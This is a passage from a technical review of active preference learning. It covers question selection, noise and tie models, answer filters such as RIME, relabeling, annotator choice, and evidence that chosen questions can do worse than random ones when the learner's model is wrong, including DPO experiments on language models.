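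The first two questions both ask whether the preferred speed is above or below 5. The second is easier because its options are further apart, which raises the reward gap from 0.2 to 4 for an owner who prefers 3. This would not help an owner who prefers 4.95, whose gap is 0.1 in both questions. As the learner narrows down the preferred speed, it runs out of questions that are both useful and easy. Bıyık and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, based on, for example, the time it takes to answer. They prove that a learner using this rule should stop as soon as every remaining question's penalty exceeds its information gain.

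Another way to avoid guesses is to let people say that two options are about equal. In the model that Bıyık and colleagues use, the person chooses option A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(δ + R(B) − R(A)))

and B by the same formula with A and B swapped. The remaining probability goes to "about equal". The number δ is the smallest difference the person can perceive, and δ = 0 gives back the Bradley-Terry model. With a reward gap of 1 and no third option, the person answers falsely 27% of the time. With the third option and δ = 1, false answers fall to 12%, and the person says "about equal" 38% of the time.

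Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules in a small user study, with 15 people for two simulated tasks (driving a car and tossing an object into a basket) and 12 for a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in a random order. People rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs they could not tell apart among these questions. After those tasks, participants compared behaviour optimised for the two learned reward functions, and on average preferred the behaviour learned through information gain (p < 0.05).

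The final comparison is the most relevant evidence, since a rating of ease does not show that an answer was true. However, volume removal is a weak baseline because it can choose pairs that are nearly identical. In separate simulations, information gain led to far fewer wrong answers than volume removal but only slightly fewer than random questions. The participants also ranked the features by importance before they began, a step meant to encourage consistent answers that ordinary users would not take.

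Hard questions can be worth asking if people can report a tie. Lee and colleagues tested this in *B-Pref* with a simulated teacher that answers "equal" whenever two clips of a four-legged robot have similar rewards. Choosing questions by the learner's uncertainty produced more ties than choosing them at random, yet the robot performed better. The learner can infer from a reported tie that the two rewards are close, whereas a forced guess may mislead it about which is higher.

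### Options can also be too different

The Bradley-Terry model implies that a choice gets easier as the gap in reward grows. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, assume instead that very dissimilar options are also hard to compare, because they offer no common ground. Their model describes a person by an ideal point w, and the person prefers whichever option is closer to it. If d(p) is the squared distance from w to option p, the probability of choosing p over q is

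Φ( [d(q) − d(p)] / [σ₀ √(d(q)² + d(p)²)] )

where Φ is an S-shaped function such as the logistic curve, and σ₀ sets the amount of noise. The denominator grows when both options are far from what the person wants.

Suppose the robot's owner prefers a speed of 5.5, with σ₀ = 0.25 and a logistic curve. The owner answers falsely 12% of the time when choosing between 4.9 and 5.1, 2% when choosing between 4.5 and 5.5, and 15% when choosing between 2 and 8. An owner who prefers 3 would find the choice between 2 and 8 easy even in this model, because 2 is close to 3. The formula also implies a minimum error rate, about 2% here, because the fraction inside Φ can never exceed 1/σ₀.

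Info-Synth constructs a question instead of searching a list of candidates. It places the two options on opposite sides of the current estimate, along the direction of greatest uncertainty. It then searches for the distance between them that would make the answer most predictable if the person's ideal point were known, which turns out to be a moderate distance.

The assumption about dissimilar options needs testing on people. The kidney study offers a related test, because people might also struggle when two patients differ in many ways at once. Boerstler and colleagues found little sign of this. People were 99% consistent on one obvious pair and 86–88% consistent on the contested pairs, although all of these pairs differed in all five features. But the study had only six repeated pairs, and it varied the number of differences rather than their size.

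### Filtering out suspicious answers

Some answers will be false however well the learner chooses its questions. A filter looks for these afterwards by checking which answers fit poorly with the rest of the data.

Most tests of filters use simulated people, because a researcher needs to know which answers are false. The benchmark by Lee and colleagues has six kinds of teacher. The first is always right. The second follows the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1, so it errs mostly on near-ties. The third gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, regardless of the question. The fourth skips a question when both clips are poor, the fifth declares a tie when the clips are similar, and the sixth is short-sighted in the way described earlier. None has more than one flaw, and none lies strategically. Lee and colleagues found that existing methods often did poorly with the two teachers that make random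 errors.

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) developed a filter for such errors in *RIME*. Their method trains a reward model and then calculates how surprising each answer is under that model:

surprise = −ln P(answer)

where P(answer) is the probability that the model gives to the answer the person actually gave. The method trains on answers whose surprise falls below a lower threshold,

−ln ρ + αρ + βₜs

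where ρ is the largest training loss among the answers it trusted at the last update, α is a constant set to 0.5, and s is the standard deviation of the surprise scores. The factor βₜ falls from 3 to 1 during training, so the filter is lenient at first and then becomes stricter. With ρ = 0.2 and s = 0.3, it initially accepts any answer to which the model gives a probability above 7%, and later requires 13%.

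RIME also has an upper threshold of 3 ln 10. An answer above this threshold has a probability of less than 1 in 1,000 under the model, and RIME reverses it, so a recorded preference for A becomes a preference for B. RIME leaves out answers between the two thresholds. It repeats the check at every training step, so an answer excluded early can return later.

A filter's accuracy depends on the model it uses, and that model is close to random at the start of training. Cheng and colleagues therefore give the reward model a warm start. Before asking any questions, the robot seeks out unfamiliar situations, and the reward model learns to predict their unfamiliarity scores.

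The table compares RIME with PEBBLE, the method it builds on, on a simulated walking robot. Each number is the score under the hidden reward, averaged over five runs.

| Simulated teacher | PEBBLE | RIME |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 877 | 959 |
| Declares a tie when clips are similar | 931 | 955 |
| Skips poor pairs | 904 | 951 |
| Short-sighted | 763 | 952 |
| Wrong on 10% of questions | 749 | 909 |
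| Wrong on 30% of questions | 431 | 741 |

RIME scored higher with every teacher, and its lead was largest when random errors were most frequent. It still needed more answers as the error rate rose. With the teacher that erred 30% of the time, RIME's score dropped to 493 when the number of answers was cut from 1,000 to 500.

The short-sighted teacher's bias may have been mild in these tasks, so the result for that teacher is limited evidence that the filter can handle systematic bias. On a four-legged robot, PEBBLE without a filter scored 623 with the short-sighted teacher and 620 with the perfect one, so short-sightedness did no harm there, perhaps because a robot that walks steadily looks much the same at the start and end of a clip. Cheng and colleagues also did not report results for the Bradley-Terry teacher, whose errors most resemble those that good questions produce.

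In the one test with people, five students with no background in robotics used 100 answers to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the answers contradicted a reward function written by experts, yet RIME learned to do consecutive backflips and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. This is impressive because random answers would be wrong about half the time, but the test covered only five people and one task. Some of the apparent errors may also have been disagreements with the experts about what a good backflip looks like.

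R2N, short for Robust-to-Noise, deals instead with irrelevant inputs, such as the sound of children playing while a robot tidies a room (Muslimani, Grooten and colleagues, 2024, *Boosting Robustness in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Sparsity*). It starts by removing 80% of the connections between the inputs and the reward model. After every 100 training updates, it drops the weakest fifth of the remaining connections and adds the same number where they would reduce the training error fastest. This helped simulated robots learn even when 90% of their inputs were random numbers. But the simulated teacher always answered according to the true reward, and the paper places false answers outside its scope. A network with fewer irrelevant inputs might have fewer ways to fit a false answer, but the experiments do not test this.

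### Asking again

Reversing a suspicious answer is risky, so the learner could instead ask the person to check it. Forhad and Shi (2026) study this in *Deep Active Re-Labeling*, using image classification rather than preferences. Their method uses part of a fixed budget to send suspicious labels back to the same annotator. A label is suspicious if its image lies close to the boundary between two categories, or if similar images have different labels. The method concentrates on the boundary cases first, gradually shifts towards the inconsistent ones, and sends each image back at most three times.

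The choice of labels to recheck matters because the second answer can also be false. Suppose the annotator errs 30% of the time, independently on each occasion, and the new label replaces the old one. Rechecking labels at random leaves the error rate at 30%. Rechecking a group in which 60% of the labels are false halves the number of errors, but rechecking a group in which only 10% are false triples it.

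With 30% of labels false, Forhad and Shi's method reached 95% accuracy on handwritten digits and corrected 39% of the false labels. Random rechecking reached 88% accuracy and corrected 11%. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, their method reached 47% accuracy, compared with 43% for random rechecking. They also simulated an annotator who confuses particular digits, such as 1 and 7. Rechecking raised the final accuracy from 70% to 85%, though a rival method, ActiveLab, reached 84%.

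These errors have a pattern, but they are not persistent, since rechecking could only have helped if the simulated annotator sometimes got the digit right on a second look. Forhad and Shi's theory also treats errors as independent, which they describe as a first approximation. A passenger who wants to seem in a hurry, however, would confirm the false answer if asked again. Preferences are also harder to check than digits, because anyone can confirm that an image shows a 7, but often only the passenger knows how much they value room.

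### Choosing who answers

When several people can answer on behalf of the same reward function, the learner can choose a person as well as a question. Forhad and Shi write the overall error rate of a group as

α = Σ pᵢαᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of questions that goes to person i, and αᵢ is that person's error rate. Sending more questions to accurate people lowers α, but those people usually cost more.

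A learner can use information gain to weigh accuracy against cost. Suppose an expert errs 5% of the time and charges five times as much as a crowd worker, who errs 20% of the time. On a question that divides the hypotheses evenly, the expert's answer is worth 0.71 bits and the crowd worker's 0.28 bits, so the crowd worker provides nearly twice as much information per unit of cost. On a harder question, the expert might err 15% of the time and the crowd worker 40%. Their answers are then worth 0.39 and 0.03 bits, and the expert provides almost three times as much information per unit of cost. It therefore makes sense to send easy questions to crowd workers and hard ones to the expert.

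A less accurate person can be more informative, because how often they make mistakes can reveal how strong a preference is. Suppose A is known to be better than B, but the gap in reward could be either 1 or 3. A careful person with β = 10 chooses A almost every time in both cases. A less careful person with β = 1 chooses A 73% of the time if the gap is 1 and 95% of the time if it is 3, so their repeated answers can distinguish the two. This works only if each person's β is known and their repeated answers are independent.

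Forhad and Shi argue that asking one person repeatedly is equivalent to asking a group with the same average error rate. The averages do match, but a second person may not share the first one's misunderstanding. If five crowd workers each err independently 20% of the time, their majority answer is wrong 5.8% of the time, which is close to the expert's rate for the same total cost. Taking the majority doesn't help if all five have misread the instructions in the same way.

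The learner also has to find out who is accurate. The obvious method, checking who agrees with the others or with the current reward model, favours people who share the majority's bias or the model's mistakes. As Liu and colleagues note, feedback for language models is noisy and subjective, and it varies between annotators, so someone who often disagrees may simply have different preferences.

### Surprising answers from a truthful person

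An answer can surprise the model because the person made a mistake or because the model is wrong. Let m be the probability that the model is right about a question, and let ε be the probability that the person answers falsely. If these two kinds of error are independent, the probability that an answer contradicting the model is false is

mε / [mε + (1 − m)(1 − ε)]

With ε = 0.1, 92% of the discarded answers are false if the model is right 99% of the time, but only 50% are false if it is right 90% of the time and 21% if it is right 70% of the time. Discarding contradictory answers removes more false answers than true ones only if the model is more accurate than the person (m > 1 − ε). The filter may have worked well for the students because, at an error rate of 40%, the model only has to be right more than 60% of the time.

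Active learning makes this condition harder to meet because it selects the pairs on which the learner's predictions are least certain, where m starts near one half. A filter can't be used on those pairs until other answers have improved the model. If those answers were false, the model may have become more confident without becoming more accurate.

The experiments with RIME show that the benefit of filtering can depend heavily on a good start. On the walking task with 10% false answers, filtering and reversing answers without the warm start gave a score of 688, compared with 749 for no filter. The difference is within the variation between runs, but there is no sign of a benefit. With the warm start, the filter raised the score from 821 to 909. On a button-pressing task with 30% false answers, the filter helped even without a warm start, raising the success rate from 22% to 65%. That task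 used 20,000 answers, compared with 500 for the walking task, so the model had far more data to recover from a poor start.

When the model is already wrong, a filter can discard a true answer, as with the passenger whose display was faulty. After ten questions, the learner's estimate was near 0.45 and it gave less than 3% probability to the range above 0.5, although the true weight was 0.6. Suppose it then asks about 0.55, the display works, and the passenger truthfully says yes. The learner had assigned that answer a probability of at most 12%, so a filter that requires at least 13% would discard it. A soft update would have multiplied the odds of 0.6 against 0.45 by 9. Discarding the answer leaves the odds unchanged, and reversing it would divide them by 9.

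### Easy questions and confident bias

An easier question helps people answer according to what they believe or how they want to appear. Suppose an honest passenger has a weight of 0.6, and the hurried passenger has the same true weight but answers as if it were 0.7. Both follow the Bradley-Terry model with β = 10. The learner asks whether the weight is above 0.65, and the true answer is no. The learner then makes the question easier by multiplying every difference between the two trips by six.

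| Passenger | False answers, original question | False answers, easier question |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 38% | 5% |
| Hurried | 62% | 95% |

The easier question nearly eliminates the honest passenger's errors but makes the hurried passenger's almost certain. A system that maximises information gain would ask both passengers this question, because the measure favours answers that are predictable under the assumed model, whether or not they are true. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is limited by the accuracy of their model of the person. The other checks would also miss the hurried passenger's errors. The answers are consistent with each other and with a weight of 0.7, so a filter would not flag them, and asking again would get the same reply.

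## Whether chosen questions do worse than random ones when the model is wrong

The hurried passenger, whose true weight is 0.6 but who answers as if it were 0.7, answers one random question in ten falsely. A learner that bisects gets four false answers in its first ten, but it and a learner that asks random questions both end up at 0.7. Choosing the questions quadrupled the share of false answers without making the final estimate worse. With the faulty display, however, choosing the questions caused the learner to reach the wrong weight.

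Active learning could fail in several ways. The mildest is that selecting questions loses its advantage when the model is wrong, so the extra computation is wasted. A more serious failure is that selection does worse than random questions would have. Separately, selection could amplify false answers, either by favouring questions that people answer falsely or by giving each false answer more influence on the estimate. Evidence of one of these failures is often not evidence of the others.

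The sceptics' general argument is that random questions resemble the choices the reward function will later have to predict. Even if no set of weights fits the person exactly, many random answers still lead to the weights that predict those choices best on average. Chosen questions come mostly from where the learner is uncertain, and the weights that fit best there may fit badly elsewhere. Concentrating questions there does no harm when the model is correct, because the true weights fit everywhere.

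### Ratings and the winner's curse

Marketing researchers documented a version of the problem in Adaptive Conjoint Analysis (ACA), a widely used commercial method. ACA asks people to rate how much better one product is than another, choosing pairs that it currently estimates to be nearly tied. Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, argue that this rule inflates the estimated partworths, small ones by a larger percentage than large ones. The cause is endogeneity, as a small example shows.

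Suppose a laptop bag can have feature A, worth 20 to the buyer, or feature B, worth 10. The learner first asks how much better A is than B. The right answer is 10, but the buyer's answer is equally likely to be 15 too high or 15 too low. The learner then asks how much the feature that now looks less valuable is worth on its own, because that question looks closer to a tie. The buyer answers the second question accurately.

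| First rating (A minus B) | Second question | Estimate of A | Estimate of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | B alone, rated 10 | 35 | 10 |
| −5 | A alone, rated 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Average | | 27.5 | 17.5 |

Both estimates are too high by 7.5 on average, which is 38% of A's true value and 75% of B's. If the learner asked about B second whatever the first rating was, its estimate of A would be 35 or 5, which averages to the correct value, 20. Its estimate of B would also be correct.

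Hauser and Toubia compare the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. A learner that picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap tends to pick a pair whose gap it has underestimated. The rating is then larger than predicted, and the learner raises its estimates.

To illustrate the size of the bias, Hauser and Toubia simulated 1,000 people with identical tastes, each answering twenty ACA questions with random errors that averaged zero. They then estimated the partworths by ordinary least squares. The table shows six of the ten features.

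| Feature | True partworth | Estimate | Excess | True willingness to pay | Estimated willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handle | 10 | 11.8 | 18.1% | $15 | $15 |
| Price ($30 less) | 20 | 23.6 | 18.0% | $30 | $30 |
| Logo | 30 | 34.0 | 13.3% | $45 | $43 |
| Closure | 40 | 45.0 | 12.4% | $60 | $57 |
| Cell phone holder | 70 | 77.4 | 10.6% | $105 | $98 |
| Boot | 100 | 111.6 | 11.6% | $150 | $142 |

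The overestimates change decisions only because they differ in percentage terms. The estimate for price is 18% too high and the one for the boot is less than 12% too high, so people appear to care more about money, relative to the boot, than they do. A manufacturer that could add the boot for $145 would wrongly leave it out.

In another test, Hauser and Toubia kept the questions that ACA had chosen but replaced the errors that had shaped those questions with new random errors. The bias disappeared. This is the clearest evidence in this literature that question selection can amplify errors in answers, even when the model is correct and the errors don't lean one way.

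Pooling people with different tastes introduces a second bias, in the opposite direction. ACA tends to ask each person directly about the features that person values least, so for each feature, the pooled answers over-represent people who care little about it. In one simulation, the estimated population averages were 41% lower than with a fixed set of questions.

It is doubtful how far this carries over to ordinary preference queries. A choice reveals only which option the person prefers, so it does not pass the full size of an error on to the estimate as a rating does. When Hauser and Toubia tested polyhedral questions that adapt to each person's choices, the bias did not differ significantly from that of a fixed design. In a Bayesian analysis, the selection rule also cancels out of the likelihood if the analyst keeps every answer and models the answers correctly. Even for ratings, the bias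 is moderate. Hauser and Toubia put it at roughly 12–18%, slightly less than the ordinary error in people's responses, which was about 21% of total utility in their data.

### A straight line through a curve

Choosing questions can also do harm when no answer influences any later question. Suppose a quantity follows the curve y = x² for x between 0 and 1, but a learner assumes it follows a straight line. The most efficient way to measure a straight line is to take half the measurements at each end, and the learner can plan them all in advance. With plenty of data, it finds the line y = x, which is right at both ends and too high everywhere between. Measurements at random points lead to the line y = x − 1/6, which is slightly wrong almost everywhere but has one sixth of the average squared error.

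With little data, the chosen points do better than random ones. If each measurement has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average squared error after 10 measurements is about 0.17 for the chosen points and 0.24 for random ones. After 100 measurements, it is 0.047 for the chosen points and 0.026 for random ones. The chosen points have the lower error for roughly the first 30 measurements, while most of the error comes from noise. After that, they have the higher error because most of it comes from the wrong model.

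Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, studied this problem for learners that choose by information gain. They measure active learning bias as

(expected loss after chosen questions) / (lowest expected loss the model allows) − 1

where the loss is −ln P(answer), averaged over the questions the model will eventually have to predict. A bias of zero means that the chosen questions led to the best available hypothesis, even if that hypothesis is wrong.

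The first simulations by Sloman and colleagues resemble the example above, with a learner that fits a straight line to data from a quadratic curve. Information gain reduced the loss faster than random sampling when the learner's model included the true curve, and both methods ended at the same level. When the learner could fit only straight lines, information gain ended with a higher loss than random sampling. The gap grew with the degree of misspecification, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the truth and the best available hypothesis.

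In these linear models, the most informative next measurement does not depend on the results so far, so a false answer could not have changed what the learner asked. The experiment therefore supports the claim that chosen questions can end with worse results than random ones, but it does not test whether choosing questions amplifies false answers.

### Gamblers who don't follow expected utility

Sloman and colleagues then turned to preferences. A simulated person could accept or refuse a gamble that wins G dollars with probability p and otherwise loses L dollars. The learner assumed expected utility, in a simple form where the value of the gamble is

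V = pGᵃ − (1 − p)Lᵃ

and the person accepts with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−βV)), which is the Bradley-Terry model with refusal worth zero. The only unknown was the exponent a, which describes how quickly larger sums lose their extra appeal. Before the first question, the learner treated all values of a between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

In one set of simulations, the person really did follow this rule. In another, the person followed cumulative prospect theory:

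V = π(p)Gᵃ − Λπ(1 − p)Lᵃ, with π(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^κ)

The loss-aversion factor Λ was between 1 and 2, and κ, between 0 and 1, set how strongly the person distorted probabilities.

Two gambles illustrate why a learner that assumes expected utility does badly here. The example uses a person with a = 0.5, κ = 0.5, Λ = 1.5 and β = 1.

| Gamble | Chance that the person accepts | Value of a that fits best under expected utility |
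|---|---|---|
| 50% to win $20, 50% to lose $10 | 47% | 0 |
| 10% to win $100, 90% to lose $5 | 44% | about 0.7 |

Neither value is the person's real exponent. Expected utility cannot represent loss aversion, so the learner has to fit the person's caution by adjusting a, and its estimate depends on which gambles it presents. Random questions lead to a value that predicts choices across the whole range of gambles as well as any single value can. Information gain favours the gambles that would give the most precise estimate of a if expected utility were true, and the value that best fits those gambles can predict choices on the rest poorly.

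Sloman and colleagues generated 200 gambles at random and ran 1,000 simulations of 100 questions each, choosing questions by information gain and at random. After every question, they measured how well the learner predicted responses to all 200 gambles. For simulated people who followed expected utility, both methods came close to the lowest possible loss, and information gain reached it sooner. For those who followed prospect theory, information gain led to systematically higher loss than random questions. The difference was generally larger for people whose choices were further from anything expected utility could describe, although the relationship was looser than in the linear case.

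This is the strongest evidence that active preference learning can end worse than random questioning, because the two methods differed only in how they chose questions. The misspecification is also realistic, since prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles better than expected utility does. However, the learner's model was unusually rigid. It had only one free parameter, so it could not fit a second feature of the person's behaviour, and a richer model might have been less affected. Later questions depended on earlier answers, so a feedback loop may have contributed to the result, but Sloman and colleagues did not separate its effect from that of unrepresentative questions.

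### Assuming more noise than there is

Active learning bias fell when the learner assumed that people choose more erratically than they do. In the gamble simulations, Sloman and colleagues set the learner's β to 0.1 while the simulated people had a β of 1. In the linear models, they raised the assumed noise tenfold, and selecting by information gain then ended with almost the same loss as random sampling.

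They considered two explanations for why assuming more noise reduced the bias. A learner that assumes more noise chooses somewhat different questions, which might be safer. It also makes vaguer predictions, which overlap more with the truth and so reduce the measured misspecification. To separate these effects, they repeated the linear simulations with the high noise assumption but used questions chosen under the low one. The bias fell by nearly the same amount, so almost all of the benefit came from the vaguer predictions.

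That limits what the remedy can do. A learner that measures only the two ends of the curve y = x² settles on the line y = x whatever noise it assumes. The penalty for a prediction that misses by e is proportional to e²/σ², where σ is the assumed noise, so a tenfold increase in σ cuts the penalty to one hundredth without moving the line. The learner becomes less confident, but its estimate is still wrong. This helps if a robot acts on its uncertainty, for example by asking for help, but a robot that simply maximises the estimated reward would behave as before.

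Assuming more noise also slows learning. If a gamble has a value of 3, a learner with β = 1 predicts a 95% chance that the person will accept it, while one with β = 0.1 predicts only 57%. For gambles near the point of indifference, the learner with β = 0.1 gets one hundredth as much information about a from each answer. Sloman and colleagues acknowledge that this protection weakens conclusions from limited data, and that a designer whose model is nearly right might lose most of the savings that motivated active learning. They also suggest mixing in exploratory questions.

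### Noisy answers, changes of mind and missing features

Keswani and colleagues tested a wider range of failures, with moral choices such as kidney allocation in mind. Each simulated person had random weights on between 3 and 15 features and answered up to 50 questions. The study compared random questions with two active methods, information gain and a simpler rule that asks about the pair closest to a tie. The learner fitted the same kind of linear model to the answers under all three methods, so any difference in accuracy came from the questions. The researchers averaged the results for each setting over 50 simulated people and checked predictions on 1,000 new comparisons. When nothing was wrong with the model or the answers, both active methods beat random questions in every case.

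The first kind of violation was noise. Information gain kept its lead over random questions when people misjudged the gap between two options (response noise), but lost most of it when their weights varied between questions (preference noise). With response noise at a standard deviation of 2, information gain moved ahead after as few as 20 questions, whereas the near-tie rule lost its lead as this noise grew.

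A likely reason for the difference is that a learner can reduce the false answers caused by response noise by asking easier questions. Suppose the gap between two options is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 2, so the answer is false 31% of the time. If the learner doubles every difference between the options, the gap becomes 2 and the rate of false answers falls to 16%. Under preference noise, doubling the differences also doubles the noise, so the rate stays at 31%. Response noise also has the form that the information-gain method assumes, so a Bayesian would hardly count it as a violation of the model. The result fits the Bayesian view that selection is safe when the error model resembles the real errors.

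In the second violation, the simulated people changed their minds, answering according to one set of weights until question 10, 20 or 30 and another set afterwards. Some switched to entirely new weights, while others dropped all but one feature or began to consider features they had ignored. With five features, information gain recovered well, and even after a switch to entirely new weights it was more accurate than random questions within 20 further questions. With ten features and a late change, both active methods were often no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the 50 questions.

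Here selection may have amplified false answers. If the change comes at question 30, nearly 60% of the 50 answers reflect the old weights, and those that contradict the new weights are false answers that all lean towards the old ones. Keswani and colleagues blame the way each new question builds on earlier answers. The chosen questions may also have made the model more certain of the old weights than random ones would have, so that later answers changed its estimate less. The simulations do not show which effect was larger. Keswani and colleagues expect active learning to recover eventually.

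The third violation was a model of the wrong form. Some simulated people scored patients with a small decision tree, some cared about combinations of features, and some used features that the learner could not see. The active methods had less of an advantage the more the person's rule differed from a linear one. When the learner was missing many features, the three methods performed similarly after 30 questions. For people who used decision trees, choosing questions by information gain was slightly better than choosing them at random if there were many features, and similar or worse if there were few.

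In most of these results, chosen questions lost their advantage over random ones, and in a few cases they ended up doing worse. Sloman and colleagues found a more severe effect. The number of questions may explain part of the difference. Keswani and colleagues fitted up to 15 weights with at most 50 answers, so a large part of the error still came from having too little data, and good questions reduce that kind of error. Sloman and colleagues fitted one number with 100 answers, so nearly all the remaining error came from the wrong model.

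### Language models

*Random Is Hard to Beat*, by Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), compares active with random selection in training language models by online Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO adjusts a model directly to make it more likely to write the preferred reply in each pair, without first fitting a separate reward function. "Online" means that the pairs come from the model as it is being trained. AI judges replaced human raters. The active method first picked the prompts on which the model was most uncertain about what to write, then the pairs of replies whose implied rewards were furthest apart.

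The table gives results for harmlessness on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. The win rate is how often the judge preferred the model's reply after this training to its reply before. The last two columns give the percentage-point change in accuracy on seven standard tests of general ability. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Judge | Model | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Ability, random | Ability, active |
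|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Beaver-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| Beaver-7B | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.2% | 60.5% | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Beaver-7B | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |

With GPT-5-mini as the judge, random pairs gave higher win rates for all three models. With Beaver-7B, a reward model trained for safety, the active method did slightly better on two models and much better on Gemma-2B. Gemma-2B's general ability also fell by almost ten points on average under random selection. The drop varied enormously between runs, and Oh and colleagues attribute it to occasional collapses that the active method avoided. A weaker judge, DeBERTa, produced the same pattern on Gemma-2B.

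Random selection had the higher win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model tested, and active selection in the other 10. On general instructions, with GPT-5 as the judge and the larger Qwen2.5-7B as the model, random pairs had a win rate of 54.7% and active ones 49.0%. Each round of questions and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

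Win rates can mislead, though. In one example with Gemma-2B and Beaver-7B, the model was returning empty replies to all 16 test prompts by step 500, but the judge still gave it a win rate above 70%.

These results support the claim that selection loses its advantage, and in some combinations it ended clearly worse than random choice. They are weak evidence about Bayesian active learning, because the tested method looks for pairs that the model already scores very differently. A learner that maximizes information gain would usually avoid such pairs, since it can predict the answer. Oh and colleagues offer a different explanation, that a pretrained model already produces such varied and relevant replies that random pairs are informative enough. Neither explanation involves false answers, and the experiments did not measure how many of the judges' labels were false.

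### Labels from real people

Zhou and Biyik provide a more direct comparison, because they used information gain and tested it with simulated and human labels. They compared their own method, PreferenceEKF, with four other ways of tracking a neural network's uncertainty on twelve simulated control tasks. With simulated labels, of which roughly 5–15% were false, active selection significantly improved learning for three of the five methods, with the largest gain for an ensemble. The gain for PreferenceEKF was not statistically significant (p = 0.077), and a method based on dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, showed no gain.

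With crowd-sourced human labels on the same twelve tasks, active selection did not beat random selection for any of the five methods, and all of them predicted the labels poorly. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the labels came from people with different preferences, which a model of one person's reward function cannot represent. If so, active selection lost its advantage because the model was misspecified, as in the simulations by Keswani and colleagues. Zhou and Biyik did not test this explanation against others, such as a higher rate of careless answers. They also ran fewer repetitions than with simulated labels, so they could have missed small gains.

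Chosen questions can still do better than random ones when real people answer them, as the hospital-bed experiment by Johnston and colleagues showed. Each participant answered for themselves, so the learner had only one set of preferences to model.

Known right answers make it easier to check whether selection favours questions that people get wrong. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, hired nine or ten people per dataset to sort 3,000 texts from each of three collections into categories. The annotators were right about 74% of the time on news stories, 79% on consumer complaints and 56% on film plots. The researchers then let several methods choose which texts to use for training. The shares below are the number of correct labels divided by the number of texts each method requested.

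| Method | News | Complaints | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random texts | 71% | 72% | 57% |
| Most uncertain texts | 66% | 67% | 50% |
| Texts that cover the whole collection | 75% | 70% | 54% |
| Uncertain and varied texts | 71% | 73% | 57% |
| Uncertain texts, several annotators each | 77% | 72% | 74% |

In the first four rows, a randomly chosen annotator labelled each text, so the differences come from the texts. The most uncertain texts received the smallest share of correct labels in all three collections, presumably because texts that are hard for the model are often hard for people too. Each gap is within one standard deviation, so this is only suggestive evidence of amplification. Methods that also selected for variety did not show a consistent drop. In preference learning, the equivalent of a hard text is often a near-tie between two options, where a false answer does less damage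 than a wrong category might.

The last row shows a method called Incremental, which collects several labels for the same text. Its budget covered only about four texts per round, compared with about twenty for the other methods, but it produced the most accurate classifier on film plots and significantly outperformed random selection. Totakura and colleagues conclude that methods designed for fallible annotators tend to do better than those that assume every label is correct. Active selection can therefore still outperform random selection with real annotators if it also accounts for their mistakes.

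Every annotator put 89 of the news stories, about 3% of the total, in the wrong category, so asking more annotators would not have helped with those. One was a report on currency traders' gloom about the dollar. The dataset lists it as world news, but nine of the ten annotators labeled it business and the tenth labeled it sport.

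## What the answers alone cannot reveal about systematic error

Those 89 news stories were found only because the dataset had an answer key, which is seldom available for preferences. If one person answers all the questions with a consistent bias, or if everyone who answers shares the same bias, the learner can only check answers against others with that bias.

### Two passengers, one record

Suppose a passenger has a true weight of 0.6 but answers every question as if it were 0.4, perhaps to seem relaxed about arriving late. The learner bisects as before. It asks about 0.5 and gets a false no. The fourth, fifth, eighth and ninth answers are also false, and the other five are true. After ten questions the learner has narrowed the weight to 0.3994–0.4004, and none of the ten answers contradicts another.

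A second passenger really does have a weight of 0.4 and answers truthfully. The learner starts with no information about either passenger, so it asks them the same first question, and they give the same answer. It then has the same record for both, so it asks them the same second question, and so on. (If it picks questions partly at random, it picks any given question with the same probability for both passengers.) Hard cuts, soft updates, vote counts and filters all work from this record, so each must treat the two passengers alike. The learner's final estimate will therefore be off by at least 0.1 for one of them.

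Adding the bias to the model doesn't help. Let b be the amount by which a passenger shifts their answers, so that someone with weight w answers as if it were w + b. The likelihood L then depends only on the sum, and if the designer treats w and b as independent beforehand, the posterior is

p(w, b | answers) ∝ L(w + b) × p(w) × p(b)

Many answers show that w + b is close to 0.4. But a truthful passenger at 0.4 and a passenger at 0.6 who shifts by −0.2 have the same sum, so the answers cannot change the prior odds between them. If the designer assumes at the start that 95% of passengers are truthful, 5% shift by −0.2, and all weights are equally likely, the learner ends up giving 95% probability to 0.4 and 5% to 0.6, and more answers will not change this. A learner that leaves b out of its model becomes nearly certain of 0.4, just as it did of 0.7 with the hurried passenger.

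Some systematic errors can be detected from the answers. The passenger with the faulty display said no at thresholds between 0.45 and 0.51 and would have said yes between 0.51 and 0.6. No single weight fits both sets of answers, so a learner that asked questions across the whole range could detect that something was wrong. It couldn't determine whether the cause was a faulty display or a real dislike of something about the trips in that range. An error is undetectable when the answers it produces fit another reward function in the hypothesis space. A more flexible reward model includes more functions that might fit, so a neural network, for example, could treat the faulty answers as an unusual preference.

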